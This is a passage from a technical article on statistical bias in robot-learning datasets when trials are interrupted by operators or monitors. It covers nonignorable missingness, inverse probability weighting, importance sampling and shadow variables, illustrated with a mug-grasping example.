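Cutting the extra step and deleting the whole trial produce the same wrong number. After the cut, an attentive analyst could notice that the log contains 100 arrivals in $s_1$ but only 50 departures. Deleting whole trials removes this discrepancy, leaving 50 of each.

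In longer trials, deletion distorts many more steps. Let $h(s')$ be the chance that a trial passing through $s'$ continues to its end without any interruption, and let $p(s' \mid s,a)$ be the true probability of reaching $s'$. Among the surviving trials, the probability becomes

$$\tilde p(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s')}{\sum_{x} p(x \mid s,a)\,h(x)}.$$

In the example, $h(s_3) = 1-d$ and $h(s_4) = 1$, which gives the estimate derived above. Deleting whole trials leaves the probabilities for an action unchanged only if $h$ is the same for every state the action can lead to. This is hard to satisfy because $h$ depends on everything that could happen later. For example, a poor grasp two seconds into a trial may lead to a stop at forty seconds, and deleting the trial then removes the grasp from the data because it turned out badly.

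Even random faults can cause bias in this way. Suppose a network fault has a 0.5 percent chance of ending a trial at each step, regardless of what the arm is doing. Half of all grasps are good and lead to a finished task in 50 steps, while the other half need corrections and take 200. Of the quick trials, 78 percent finish without a fault, compared with 37 percent of the slow ones. Deleting the interrupted trials therefore raises the share of good grasps in the data from 50 percent to 68 percent. Dropping only the step in which the fault occurred would not have caused this shift. The effect would be negligible at the phone-packing fleet's fault rate, but it might matter in a laboratory with an unreliable network and long tasks.

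Whole-trial selection has a similar effect in methods that train a robot on its best attempts. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) cites earlier findings that selecting for very high returns may "count on luck", because it favours chance outcomes over reliable choices. If the swings that ended badly are removed, a swing that ended well by chance looks like a good decision.

According to the same analysis, imitating successes is a cautious way to improve a policy if the criterion for success matches the real objective. This helps to explain why deletion can be reasonable for behaviour cloning. Suppose the robot swings 100 times and takes the careful path 100 times, and deletion removes the 50 swings that ended in $s_3$. A clone of the remaining 150 trials would swing a third of the time, an improvement on half, because it copies how often each action appears and deletion makes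 the risky swings rarer. A learner that estimates values from the same trials would swing every time, because its estimates depend on how well each action turned out and deletion makes swinging look better.

### Ignorable and nonignorable missingness

Statisticians have a general vocabulary for this distinction, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, bring to reinforcement learning. Let $\eta_t = 1$ if the log still continues at time $t$, and $\eta_t = 0$ if it has ended. Let $\mathcal{H}_t$ stand for everything recorded before time $t$. The missingness is ignorable if

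$$\eta_{t+1} \perp (r_t, s_{t+1}) \mid \mathcal{H}_t, s_t, a_t, \eta_t,$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". Whether the log continues may depend on anything already recorded, but given all that, it must not depend on the reward and next state that would come next. If it does depend on them, the missingness is nonignorable.

The older names for the two cases, "missing at random" and "missing not at random", can mislead. If a monitor halts the arm whenever its recorded speed exceeds a limit, the halts are entirely predictable, but the data after each halt are still "missing at random" because the recorded speed fully explains the halt.

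Wang and colleagues prove that under ignorable missingness an analyst can estimate a policy's value from the recorded steps alone, and with enough data the estimate will be right. Under nonignorable missingness, the estimate can be wrong even with plenty of data. The result assumes that a log that stops early still contains every step before the stop, so it supports truncating a trial at the interruption but not deleting it. As with the random network fault, deleting the trial can turn an ignorable stop into a nonignorable loss of the earlier steps.

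In one simulation, a higher reward made a log more likely to end. In the ignorable version, the chance of ending depended on the previous reward, which was already in the log. In the nonignorable version, it depended on the reward just earned, and the ending removed that reward from the log. With 500 logs of up to 10 steps, the average error was −0.03 in the ignorable version and −0.60 in the nonignorable version. Doubling the number of logs left the nonignorable error at −0.61, and the share of repetitions in which the nominal 95 percent confidence interval contained the true value fell from 90 to 82 percent.

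The error is negative because deleting interrupted trials removed the good outcomes from this simulation. In robot datasets, deletion more often removes bad outcomes, which pushes the estimate upwards, but some operators also stop fast, successful motions because they look alarming. An analyst should not assume the direction of the bias without knowing why operators stopped the trials.

Bias in the estimated values also does not always change which policy looks best. Wang and colleagues took 4,490 complete hospital records of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and artificially cut some of them short. Records were more likely to be cut when patients were about to become more alert, as if doctors had discharged them. When only the remaining steps were used, the estimated value of the doctors' usual treatment fell from 1.08 to 0.50. The estimates for three computer-generated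 treatment policies fell by about 0.7 each, and the ranking of all four stayed the same, probably in part because the cuts did not depend directly on treatment. Emergency stops tend to cluster around particular actions, so they are more likely to change the ranking of robot policies.

Wang and colleagues point out that nonignorable missingness reduces to the ignorable kind if the state and action fully determine what happens next. Knowing the state and action then fixes the outcome, so the interruption cannot depend on anything more about it. In a deterministic simulator, deleting interrupted trials can therefore remove all evidence about an action, but it cannot make the action look better than it is by removing only its unlucky outcomes. On real robots, the recorded state and action seldom determine the outcome. Even if physics fixed the mug's path exactly, the recorded state leaves out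 how slippery the handle is, so the same recorded state and action can lead to different outcomes.

Wang and colleagues also stress that recorded data alone cannot show which kind of missingness produced them. Suppose a log contains 100 swings, of which fifty continue to $s_4$ and earn 2/3, and the other fifty stop in $s_1$. If the operator stopped half the swings at random, the stopped ones would have gone just as well, and a swing is worth 2/3. If the operator stopped those fifty because the mug was beginning to slip, a swing is worth 1/3. The log is the same in both cases, but the robot should swing in the first and take the careful path in the second. Telling the cases apart requires outside knowledge, such as the operator's account, a video from another angle, or a test in which nobody intervenes.

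Losing individual rewards can create the same problem. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) considers logs in which some rewards are missing, for instance because values beyond a certain limit were not recorded. When a reward's size affects whether it is missing, selection bias remains even after the analyst accounts for the state and action. This could happen with a robot rewarded for gentle contact if its force sensor stops reporting during hard impacts.

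A truncated log still contains some information about what came next. Statisticians call a record right-censored when they know that an event had not yet happened when observation ended. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) contrasts this with data missing not at random, which it describes as a complete lack of information about the missing value. If an operator stops a walking robot after 40 seconds, we know that it can stay upright for at least 40 seconds, and deleting the trial discards that information. But an analyst who keeps the trial and enters 40 seconds as the time of the fall will underestimate how long the robot can walk, even if the stops had nothing to do with its balance.

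### What prompts people to step in

The best recent evidence on whether real supervisors satisfy these conditions comes from a human study in *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that learn from human interventions. Eight people with remote-control experience each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks. They watched camera views of the whole workspace and the gripper, and could take over with a hand controller. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions, of which people controlled about 40,000.

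Because the study took place in simulation, Teegavarapu and colleagues could train a strong reference policy for each task and use its value function to judge every moment of every run. They first asked whether people stepped in when the robot took a bad action. They compared the value of the robot's action with that of the best action in the same state, and the ratio was almost identical whether or not a person intervened. What did separate the two groups was progress. For each moment they computed

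$$V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k}),$$

the change in the state's value over the previous $k$ steps. Takeovers tended to follow a plateau or a drop. The participants were reacting to a robot that had stopped getting anywhere, and this held for all eight of them. The study's protocol probably contributed to this result, since participants were to step in when they judged the behaviour unsuccessful or the progress insufficient.

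By the time a person reacts to a stall, it has already happened and is in the log. If the recorded state includes everything that matters for what happens next, a decision to interrupt based on earlier states carries no extra information about the next outcome, so the pruning lemma applies to discarding only the interrupted steps. Deleting whole trials, however, biases the dataset because it selectively removes stalled attempts, including the grasps and approaches that led to the stalls.

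The favorable result also depends on that assumption about the recorded state. Suppose a robot arm is pulling at a mug stuck to a sticky table. After three failed pulls, the camera image is the same as before the first one, but the operator now knows that the mug is stuck and takes over. In the remaining data, most pulls from that image are on mugs that came loose easily. The loss is ignorable given the whole history, since the log includes the three failures, but a learner that uses only the current image still overestimates the value. Wang and colleagues note that an analyst can handle such cases by adding the relevant history to the state, which here could be a count of recent failed pulls.

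Stalled progress explains some of the timing of interventions but leaves much of it unexplained. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simple model that assigns one probability of intervention when progress falls below a threshold and another when it does not. On held-out data, the model identified 61 percent of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5 percent of the moments it flagged were real interventions. A model based on bad single actions scored 45 and 11 percent on these two measures, and random guessing at the observed rate scored 8 percent on both. The unexplained part does not harm the estimates if it comes from wandering attention, but it might if people were responding to something they saw that the model did not use.

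The outcome of a human takeover is weak evidence of whether the robot's own attempt would have succeeded or failed, so it can't reliably stand in for the missing result. It does not match the uninterrupted value, and the study also found that participants' corrections were often poor. An average correcting action put the robot on course to need 3.2 times as many steps to the goal as the reference policy would, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30 percent of the takeovers, the robot ended further from success than it started.

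Supervisors also differ in when they intervene. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people recordings of a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels and let them intervene once in each of four scenarios. Everyone saw the same behaviour until they stepped in, so any difference in timing came from the people. Novices intervened earlier than participants with intermediate or substantial experience, citing visible signs such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. More experienced participants gave the robot time to recover, and one person described a rule of waiting 10 to 20 seconds.

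The same robot can thus produce different datasets depending on who supervises it. A novice stops many attempts that would have recovered, so deleting those trials removes good attempts as well as bad ones. In one of the four scenarios, the robot explored more on its own than with human help. An experienced operator's stops contain a higher share of real failures, so deleting them probably inflates the estimates more per trial. Only five of the participants counted as experienced, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere, but it is still a good reason to record who was supervising. If a laboratory gives its hardest tasks to its best operators and records neither the task's difficulty nor the operator, the operator's identity becomes another hidden variable linking stops to outcomes.

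### Late stops and unseen cues

People also intervene late, and the delay affects which steps a given deletion rule removes. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had human experts supervise simulated cars and observed several kinds of delay, although they had not asked the experts to delay. Sometimes an expert failed to react in time, or saw a mistake develop and waited to see if the car would recover. In some cases the expert took control too late to prevent the crash.

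Suppose a team trims the last second of recording before every emergency stop to remove the messy part. If the operator reacts half a second after the mug slips, the trim removes the slip and the swing looks harmless, but if the operator takes a second and a half, the slip stays in the data. The same cleaning rule produces a larger bias with an alert operator than with a slow one. For a learner that estimates values, a late stop may be useful because the log shows more of the mistake's consequences.

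Learners that imitate the operator have the opposite problem. When the operator intervenes late, the corrections show how to escape an emergency but seldom how to avoid one. Zhu and colleagues trained policies for a simulated humanoid on equally large sets of corrections from an automated expert, varying only how late the expert intervened. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

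Because interventions can come late, the absence of one also doesn't show that a stretch of driving was fine. Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier method that learns to favour states which did not lead to an intervention. On a simulated motorway, it drove fastest but ended every test run early, by crashing or leaving the road, after an average of 130 distance units. A method that imitated the experts' corrections averaged 510 units and ended 85 percent of its runs early. Zhu and colleagues attribute the earlier method's failure to its assumption that experts intervene promptly, which made it rate risky states too highly. On a roundabout and at an intersection, it did about as well as plain imitation. Anyone who keeps only uninterrupted trials makes a similar assumption, that someone would have intervened promptly if those trials had become risky.

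Automatic monitors create a different problem because they react quickly. The pruning lemma requires that the interruption come before the step's outcome, or at least not depend on it. A force limit that halts the arm within a few milliseconds of an impact does depend on the outcome. If the log has one entry every tenth of a second, the impact and the halt fall into the same entry. Discarding that entry also discards the impact, so the remaining entries show contact without collisions. It is safer to keep the entry in which the monitor fired and discard only what follows.

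The bias is hardest to detect when the operator reacts to cues that the robot's sensors miss. Suppose the mug's handle is wet in 20 percent of trials, but the camera cannot detect the water. A swing succeeds 90 percent of the time with a dry handle and 10 percent with a wet one, so its true success rate is 74 percent. The operator notices the water and stops three quarters of the wet trials just before the swing would have succeeded or failed. Of every 100 attempts, 80 dry and 5 wet ones remain, and the swing appears to succeed in about 85 percent of them. Although the stop came before the outcome, both depended on the water, so the missing data are nonignorable whether the team discards the step or the whole trial.

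In robot learning, the supervisor often sees things that the policy can't. Teegavarapu and colleagues, for example, trained their real arm's policies for unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg using only images from a wrist camera. The supervisor, who also reset the objects by hand, could presumably see the whole table. A fold of cloth outside the camera's view could then both prompt a takeover and cause an attempt to fail, and the policy's data would not show the fold.

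A cue the robot didn't record is harmless if it is unrelated to the task, such as a ringing phone that makes the operator pause the robot. Telling harmless cues from harmful ones requires asking the operator. Zhu and colleagues asked their human experts to rate each delayed intervention on a four-level scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or that nobody could prevent. They note that these ratings can be collected after all the data are in. Asking operators what they had noticed would take a few seconds per stop, and their answers could show which stops depended on something the robot didn't record.

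## Reweighting by the probability of being recorded

If an analyst can learn from the operators or a written storage rule how often each kind of trial went missing, they can correct the estimates by reweighting the remaining trials, without recovering the deleted ones. If one kind of trial had a one in ten chance of staying in the dataset, each remaining trial of that kind counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for the missing trials. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, because a trial with recording probability $p$ gets an importance weight of $1/p$.

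### Counting survivors more than once

In the mug example, a swing leads from $s_1$ with equal chance to $s_3$, for a reward of 0, or to $s_4$, for 2/3, while the careful path is worth 1/2. Say 1,000 swings pass through $s_1$, 500 reach each state, and somebody deletes 90 percent of the trials that reached $s_3$. The 50 that remain barely lower the plain average:

$$\frac{50\cdot 0 + 500\cdot\frac{2}{3}}{50+500} = 0.606$$

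The robot would swing. Weights of 10 for the $s_3$ trials and 1 for the $s_4$ trials restore the correct value:

$$\frac{10\cdot 50\cdot 0 + 1\cdot 500\cdot\frac{2}{3}}{10\cdot 50+1\cdot 500} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The same thing works for any quantity $f(x)$ that one might want to average over trials $x$. Let $\eta = 1$ if the trial stays in the dataset and $\eta = 0$ if it doesn't, and let $p(x)$ be the chance that it stays. Then

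$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\eta}{p(x)}\,f(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}[\eta \mid x]}{p(x)}\,f(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}[f(x)].$$

The derivation allows $p(x)$ to depend on the trial's outcome, so in principle the method can handle nonignorable missingness. However, $p(x)$ must be greater than zero, because if a kind of trial is never recorded, the dataset has no examples of it to weight.

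The calculation above divides by the sum of the weights. If all 1,000 visits were counted, the analyst can divide by 1,000 instead. That is better in this example because the $s_3$ trials score zero, so the answer no longer depends on how many of them happened to be recorded. This advantage would disappear if a dropped mug carried a 5-point penalty.

### What the weights cost in precision

After 90 percent deletion, the estimate of how often a swing goes wrong rests on 50 trials. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise estimate:

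$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the 1,000 swings:

| $s_3$ trials deleted | $s_3$ trials left | Weight of each | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 2 | 0.444 | 0.333 | 667 |
| 90% | 50 | 10 | 0.606 | 0.333 | 182 |
| 99% | 5 | 100 | 0.660 | 0.333 | 20 |

The dataset in the last row holds 505 trials, but after weighting they give only about as much information as 20 equally weighted trials. The weighted estimate of 0.333 also assumes that exactly five $s_3$ trials survive. If only one survives by chance, the estimate rises to 0.56, which is high enough for the robot to swing. At most one survives in about 4 percent of such datasets.

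With correct weights and a large dataset, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches the original number of trials divided by the average of $1/p$ over all of them, including the deleted ones. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) derives a more general form of this limit. For 90 percent deletion, the average is $(1+10)/2 = 5.5$, so the limit is $1{,}000/5.5 \approx 182$. The limit never exceeds the number of records that survived.

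The figure computed from an actual dataset is least reliable when it matters most. In one of Bücker's simulations, with two million records, the limit was 96,000, but three random draws gave 88,000, 110,000 and 18,000. The error can be larger in the mug example. With 99.9 percent deletion, the 1,000 swings are worth about 2, but in three out of five such datasets no $s_3$ trial survives. Every remaining weight is then 1, and the formula returns 500.

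Even the limit is only a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that its derivation takes too many shortcuts for it to be a reasonable approximation. One shortcut is that the formula uses only the weights and ignores the quantity being averaged. This does no harm in the mug example, where the two outcomes are equally common. But if only a tenth of swings reached $s_3$, and 90 percent of those were deleted, the formula would give an effective sample size of 526, while the estimate would be about as precise as one from 110 complete trials. The formula would overstate the precision because the rare bad outcomes, which carry most of the information about risk, also have the large weights.

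*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) offers a partial check. It fits a heavy-tailed curve to the largest weights and estimates how heavy the tail is with a number, $\hat{k}$. When $\hat{k}$ is above 0.5, the effective sample size computed from the raw weights is highly unreliable. Replacing the largest weights with smoothed values from the fitted curve keeps the effective sample size useful up to a $\hat{k}$ of about 0.7. The check can't help when the large weights are missing from the dataset, as in the case that returned 500.

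### Forced actions and missing records

The term "importance weight" is used for two different corrections. The weights described so far correct for missing records, while the other kind corrects for actions that the robot would not have chosen. When a supervisor takes over and the whole trial stays in the log, every recording probability is 1, so the first correction has no effect, but the log contains both the robot's actions and the supervisor's.

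A small task from Armstrong's paper on off-policy Monte Carlo illustrates the second correction. After a first step that earns nothing, the robot picks action $a$, for a reward of −1, or action $b$, for −3. Its own policy $\pi$ picks each half the time, so the value without interruptions is −2. If a supervisor imposes $b$ in 80 percent of trials, the log contains $a$ in 10 percent and $b$ in 90 percent, and the plain average is −2.8.

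Importance sampling weights each trial by how much more or less likely the robot alone would have been to act as recorded. If $\rho$ is the combined behaviour of robot and supervisor, the weight for the return after time $t$ is

$$w = \prod_{k>t} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\rho(a_k \mid s_k)}.$$

Here a trial with $a$ gets a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, and one with $b$ gets $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$. In 100 trials, each action ends up with a total weight of 50, and the average goes back to −2. Ordinary importance sampling divides the weighted sum by the number of trials, and weighted importance sampling divides it by the sum of the weights. The ordinary version is unbiased but can give values that no trial could produce, while the weighted version always stays within the range of the recorded returns.

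A dataset with both forced actions and missing data needs both weights, multiplied together, because each corrects only one of these problems. In the mug example nobody forced an action, so every policy ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 0.606. No data is missing in Armstrong's task, so weighting by $1/p$ does not change the −2.8.

Policy ratios matter for Monte Carlo methods, which average the returns of complete trials. Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa don't need them, because their updates don't take the next action from the log.

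### When policy ratios fail to converge

Armstrong considers combined behaviour that changes from one trial to the next. In trial $n$, the robot follows its own policy in each state with probability $1-\theta_n$ and another policy with probability $\theta_n$. Armstrong does not discuss interruptions in this paper, but the other policy can represent a supervisor, and $\theta_n$ how often the supervisor steps in.

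If $\theta_n$ stays below some fixed number less than 1, both versions of importance sampling converge to the correct values, provided that the robot's own policy reaches every state and action. Problems arise when the supervisor intervenes more and more often, as in the counterexample, where the supervisor always imposes $b$ and $\theta_n = 1 - 1/(n\log n)$. Action $a$ then appears in trial $n$ with probability $1/(2n\log n)$. These probabilities add up to infinity, so $a$ occurs infinitely often, but very rarely. The expected number of occurrences is less than two in the first million trials, and about 0.35 between the millionth and the trillionth.

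When $a$ does occur, its weight is $n \log n$, which exceeds the number of trials so far. If it occurs in trial 1,000, its weight is about 6,900, while the weights of all the trials with $b$ total about 500. The ordinary importance sampling estimate then jumps to about −8.4, although no trial can return less than −3, and the weighted estimate jumps to about −1.1. During the long run of $b$ that follows, the ordinary estimate drifts towards −1.5 and the weighted one towards −3, until the next $a$ makes them jump again. Neither settles at −2, even though the robot generates every possible history infinitely often.

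Armstrong also proves a sufficient condition for convergence. Let $\sigma_n = 1/(1-\theta_n)$, the largest factor by which a single choice can multiply a weight. Both versions converge if $\sigma_n$ eventually stops decreasing, the robot's own policy visits every state and action, and for some $\delta > 0$ and all large $n$,

$$\sigma_n^{\sqrt{\log n}} < n^{1-\delta}.$$

The condition is roughly that a trial must not outweigh all the trials before it, even if it passes through a slowly growing number of supervised states. The counterexample violates this condition with a single supervised state. A supervisor who leaves the robot alone with probability $1/\log(n)$ on trial $n$ satisfies the condition. This schedule resembles the one Orseau and Armstrong use for safe interruptibility. Convergence may still be slow. By the millionth trial, each supervised state can multiply a weight by 13.8,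 so a trial that passes through three of them without interference can count 2,600 times.

The estimates also converge, however often the supervisor steps in, if the supervisor has at least some fixed, nonzero probability of picking each action the robot might have chosen. A supervisor who always responds in the same way does not guarantee this.

The reweighted estimate can converge even when its variance is infinite, in which case a standard error computed from the log is meaningless. In Armstrong's example, a robot can repeat a rewarded step, succeeding each time with probability $p$. The supervisor lets it continue with probability $q$ each time and otherwise ends the trial. A run of $l$ successes appears in the log with probability proportional to $(pq)^l$ and gets a weight of $1/q^l$. The variance depends on the squared weight, so its terms scale as $l^2(p/q)^l$, and their sum is infinite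 whenever $q \le p$. This happens, for example, if a parcel robot succeeds 90 percent of the time and an operator ends the trial in one round out of ten.

The mathematics also relies on the supervisor making a fresh decision in every state. In an appendix, Armstrong gives an example where this assumption fails. A robot can earn 1 in each of two consecutive states, and the supervisor always takes over in exactly one of them, chosen at random. Each state looks well covered when checked separately, because the robot acts for itself there half the time, but the log never contains a trial in which it earned both rewards. Reweighting therefore gives the two states the same value, although a robot in the first state can still earn two rewards and a robot in the second only one. Real operators may well behave like this, for instance by relaxing after they have rescued a trial once.

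### Weights for missing steps

Wang and colleagues apply inverse probability weighting to logs that stop early. Their method starts from the consistency rule for action values, which says that $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ averages to zero in every state and for every action. Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over the actions that the target policy would choose. They write $Q^\pi$ as a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and action, $\xi(s,a)$, and look for the coefficients that satisfy

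$$\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i,t} \frac{\eta_{i,t+1}}{1-\lambda_{i,t+1}}\;\xi(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\left[\,r_{i,t} + \gamma V^\pi(s_{i,t+1}) - Q^\pi(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\right] = 0.$$

The sum runs over $n$ logs of up to $T$ steps. $\eta_{i,t+1}$ is 1 if log $i$ contains the outcome of step $t$. $\lambda_{i,t+1}$ is the probability that a log that has lasted until step $t$ ends before recording that outcome, so $1-\lambda_{i,t+1}$ is the probability that the outcome is recorded. Both probabilities may depend on the outcome itself. Without the fraction, the formula would be an ordinary value estimate from incomplete data. The coefficients can still be found by solving a set of linear equations when the fraction is included.

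Each step needs only its own recording probability, even late in a trial, because the bracket averages to zero in every state, including states the log rarely reaches. This is no longer enough if someone deletes whole trials. Consider a trial with ten risky moments, each with a 20 percent chance of a stop. If the log ends at the stop, a recorded risky step gets a weight of $1/0.8 = 1.25$. If someone deletes every interrupted trial, the whole trial stays in the dataset with probability $0.8^{10} = 0.107$, and all its steps need a weight of 9.3.

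The same weights work in fitted Q evaluation, a method that works with neural networks. It repeatedly trains a function $Q_k$ to predict the reward plus the discounted value that the previous version, $Q_{k-1}$, assigns to the next state. The only change Wang and colleagues make is to multiply each squared prediction error by $\eta_{i,t+1}/(1-\lambda_{i,t+1})$.

In the simulation with nonignorable missingness, the weights removed almost all of the bias. With 1,000 logs, the average error shrank from −0.614 to −0.023, and the share of 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value rose from 82 to 94 percent. The spread of the estimates hardly changed, rising from 0.59 to 0.60.

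The loss of precision was small because the test was mild. In an average state, a log had about a 10 percent chance of ending at a step with a reward of 0 and a 21 percent chance at a step with a reward of 3. The weights therefore stayed mostly between 1 and 1.3, whereas an operator who conscientiously uses a stop button could make weights of 10 or 100 necessary. Wang and colleagues also gave the estimator the correct formula for $\lambda$, with only its coefficients unknown. A more flexible version that had to learn part of the formula did about as well, with a bias of 0.003 and 93 percent coverage.

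The weights raised the estimate here because high rewards ended the logs. When danger ends them, low rewards are the more likely to do so. If the sign of the reward's coefficient in the formula for $\lambda$ is flipped, a reward of −3 ends the log 21 percent of the time and a reward of 3 only about 4 percent. The unweighted estimate is then too high, and the weights have to lower it. Overestimating an action's value does more harm than underestimating it, because the learner favors the overestimated action, as it did the swing, whereas an underestimated one may just go unused. The records that need large weights are also now near misses and accidents that the operator failed to prevent, and good operators leave few of those.

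On the hospital records that Wang and colleagues artificially cut short, the weights raised the estimated value of the doctors' usual treatment from 0.50 to 0.99, close to the 1.08 from the complete records. For the three computer-generated policies, the weighted estimates were too high by less than 0.1. On the original records, about 72 percent of which were incomplete, the weights changed each of the four estimates by at most 0.12, well within the standard errors. Early discharge may have mattered little there, or the model of who left early may have omitted important factors, but we can't tell which without the missing records.

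Wang and colleagues also set a minimum of 0.01 for the estimated probability to prevent extreme weights, so no record counts more than 100 times. Such limits are common and usually sensible, but they bring back some of the bias when the true probability is below the minimum. If the mug dataset had lost 99.9 percent of its $s_3$ trials, each remaining one would need a weight of 1,000. With a limit of 100, the estimate would be 0.606 however large the dataset, the same as if 90 percent of those trials had been deleted and no correction applied.

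The theory covers logs that stop and never resume. After a takeover, the robot often gets control back, which leaves a gap in the middle of the log. Wang and colleagues think weighting could extend to such gaps, but each case would need its own model of the recording probability and sometimes further assumptions.

### Shadow variables

Reweighting requires the recording probability, which is seldom known. If missingness is ignorable, an analyst can estimate this probability by training a classifier to predict from the recorded data whether a log will continue. But in that case, a log that merely ends early needs no weights. When the stop depends on the missing outcome, the classifier would need that outcome as an input. According to *Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing Data* (2015), even assuming a particular formula for the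 missingness may not be enough to determine the answer.

One solution is to use a shadow variable, $Z$, which is logged even when the outcome is not. Among cases with recorded outcomes, $Z$ must help predict the outcome, given the state and action. But given the state, action and outcome, $Z$ must not help predict whether the outcome was recorded.

To see why this helps, suppose the arm measures its grip on the mug just before each of the 1,000 swings, and the operator can't see the reading. Half the grips are firm and half are weak. Of the firm ones, 80 percent lead to $s_4$, compared with 20 percent of the weak ones. The operator stops 90 percent of the trials that enter $s_3$, and those logs end before they show it:

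| Grip | Swings | Logs that show $s_4$ | Logs that show $s_3$ | Logs that end in $s_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 500 | 400 | 10 | 90 |
| Weak | 500 | 100 | 40 | 360 |

The analyst knows these counts but not the operator's rule. Let $w_4$ and $w_3$ be the unknown weights. Since the operator reacts to the outcome and not to the grip, the same two weights apply in both rows, and in each row the weighted logs must add up to 500:

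$$400\,w_4 + 10\,w_3 = 500, \qquad 100\,w_4 + 40\,w_3 = 500$$

The only solution is $w_4 = 1$ and $w_3 = 10$, which matches the rule the operator followed. Without the grip reading, we would have only one equation for two unknowns. Wang and colleagues use the same idea in the flexible version of their method, with one equation for each range of values of the shadow variable.

Such a variable is hard to find. Wang and colleagues cite a study of children's mental health in which some teachers' assessments were missing. A parent's report served as the shadow variable, since it should agree with the teacher's view but is unlikely to affect whether the teacher fills in the form. For the hospital records, Wang and colleagues used the patient's level of consciousness four hours earlier. Using an earlier state in this way would probably fail on a robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people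 step in after a stretch without progress, so earlier states directly affect the decision to intervene.

The best candidates for a shadow variable on a robot are readings that the operator can't see, hear or guess, such as motor current, grip force or the wear on a gripper pad. Bücker re-examined a credit-scoring study and found no usable shadow variable, because a lender that selects applicants by predicted repayment already uses the characteristics that predict it. The same problem arises when an operator watches a camera feed, since anything visible in the feed that predicts a dropped mug is also a reason to stop the trial.

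A hidden sensor may still fail the second condition if the operator acts before the outcome. Suppose water on a handle weakens the measured grip, and the operator can see the water. Among the mugs that would have slipped, the operator stops the wet ones more often than the dry ones. The grip reading then predicts the stop even when the outcome is known, and the two equations give the wrong weights. The method is easier to defend when the operator responds to something that has already happened, such as the mug slipping in the gripper. *Nonparametric inference about mean functionals of nonignorable nonresponse data* (2021) notes that one generally can't test the shadow variable assumption with the observed data without making another untestable assumption. Wang and colleagues advise a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the estimate under different choices to see how much it changes.

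A valid shadow variable can also be too weak to help much. If 52 percent of firm grips and 48 percent of weak grips led to $s_4$, the two equations would be nearly the same. They would still give weights of 1 and 10 if the log counts exactly matched their expected values. But one extra $s_3$ log among the firm grips would lower the estimated value of $s_1$ from 0.33 to 0.22, and one fewer would raise it to 0.40. With the strong grip sensor, one extra log changes the estimate by only 0.01.

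Bücker studies this problem in general and finds that the usual safeguard can hide it. The safeguard is to build a valid confidence interval by testing many strengths of the link between outcome and missingness and keeping those that the data don't rule out. With a weak shadow variable, that range should be very wide. But stronger links produce more extreme weights, and the search stops when too few effective records remain. In Bücker's example, it stops at a strength of 1.5 with a thousand records and only 2.4 with a million. The resulting interval is finite and looks like an ordinary result. Outcomes with only two values, such as success and failure, avoid this problem because their weights stay bounded, so the interval is correctly unbounded when the data contain too little information. For a robot team with a doubtful shadow variable, a plain success label may therefore be safer to analyse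 than a finely graded reward.

Wei and colleagues found a convenient shadow variable for a narrower problem, in which only the reward is missing and the log continues. They use the next state. If a force sensor cuts out during a hard impact, for instance, the next camera image may still show that the mug has tilted. They also avoid inverse weights. Instead, they look for a "bridge function" $b(s,a,s')$ that equals the reward on average:

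$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,b(s,a,s') \mid r, s, a\,\right] = r$$

Suppose gentle contact earns 1 and leaves the mug upright 90 percent of the time, while hard contact earns 0 and leaves it upright 30 percent of the time. The function that satisfies the equation assigns 1.17 to an upright mug and −0.5 to a tilted one. Neither value is a possible reward, but they average to 1 after gentle contact and 0 after hard contact. An analyst can fit the function where the reward is known and use it to fill in values where the reward is missing. But the next state has to be informative enough. With three reward levels and only two distinguishable next states, such a function generally won't exist.

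In simulations with 20 to 80 percent of rewards missing, this method's error kept shrinking as the data grew, while the error of inverse weighting levelled off because a bias remained. The comparison is somewhat unfair to weighting, since Wei and colleagues adapted a scheme that Wang's team had designed for logs that end early. A more important problem for interrupted trials is that an emergency stop usually removes the next state along with the reward, so the bridge function has no data to use.

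### The time survived before a stop

When the outcome of interest is how long a robot keeps going, a stopped trial contains information that the methods above don't use. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* uses it, and combines policy ratios and recording probabilities in one formula. It considers a single decision per trial, such as which gait a walking robot should use, and estimates the chance that a trial lasts longer than time $t$:

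$$\hat V(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\rho(a_i \mid x_i)} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{1}\{T_i > t\}}{G(t \mid x_i, a_i)}$$

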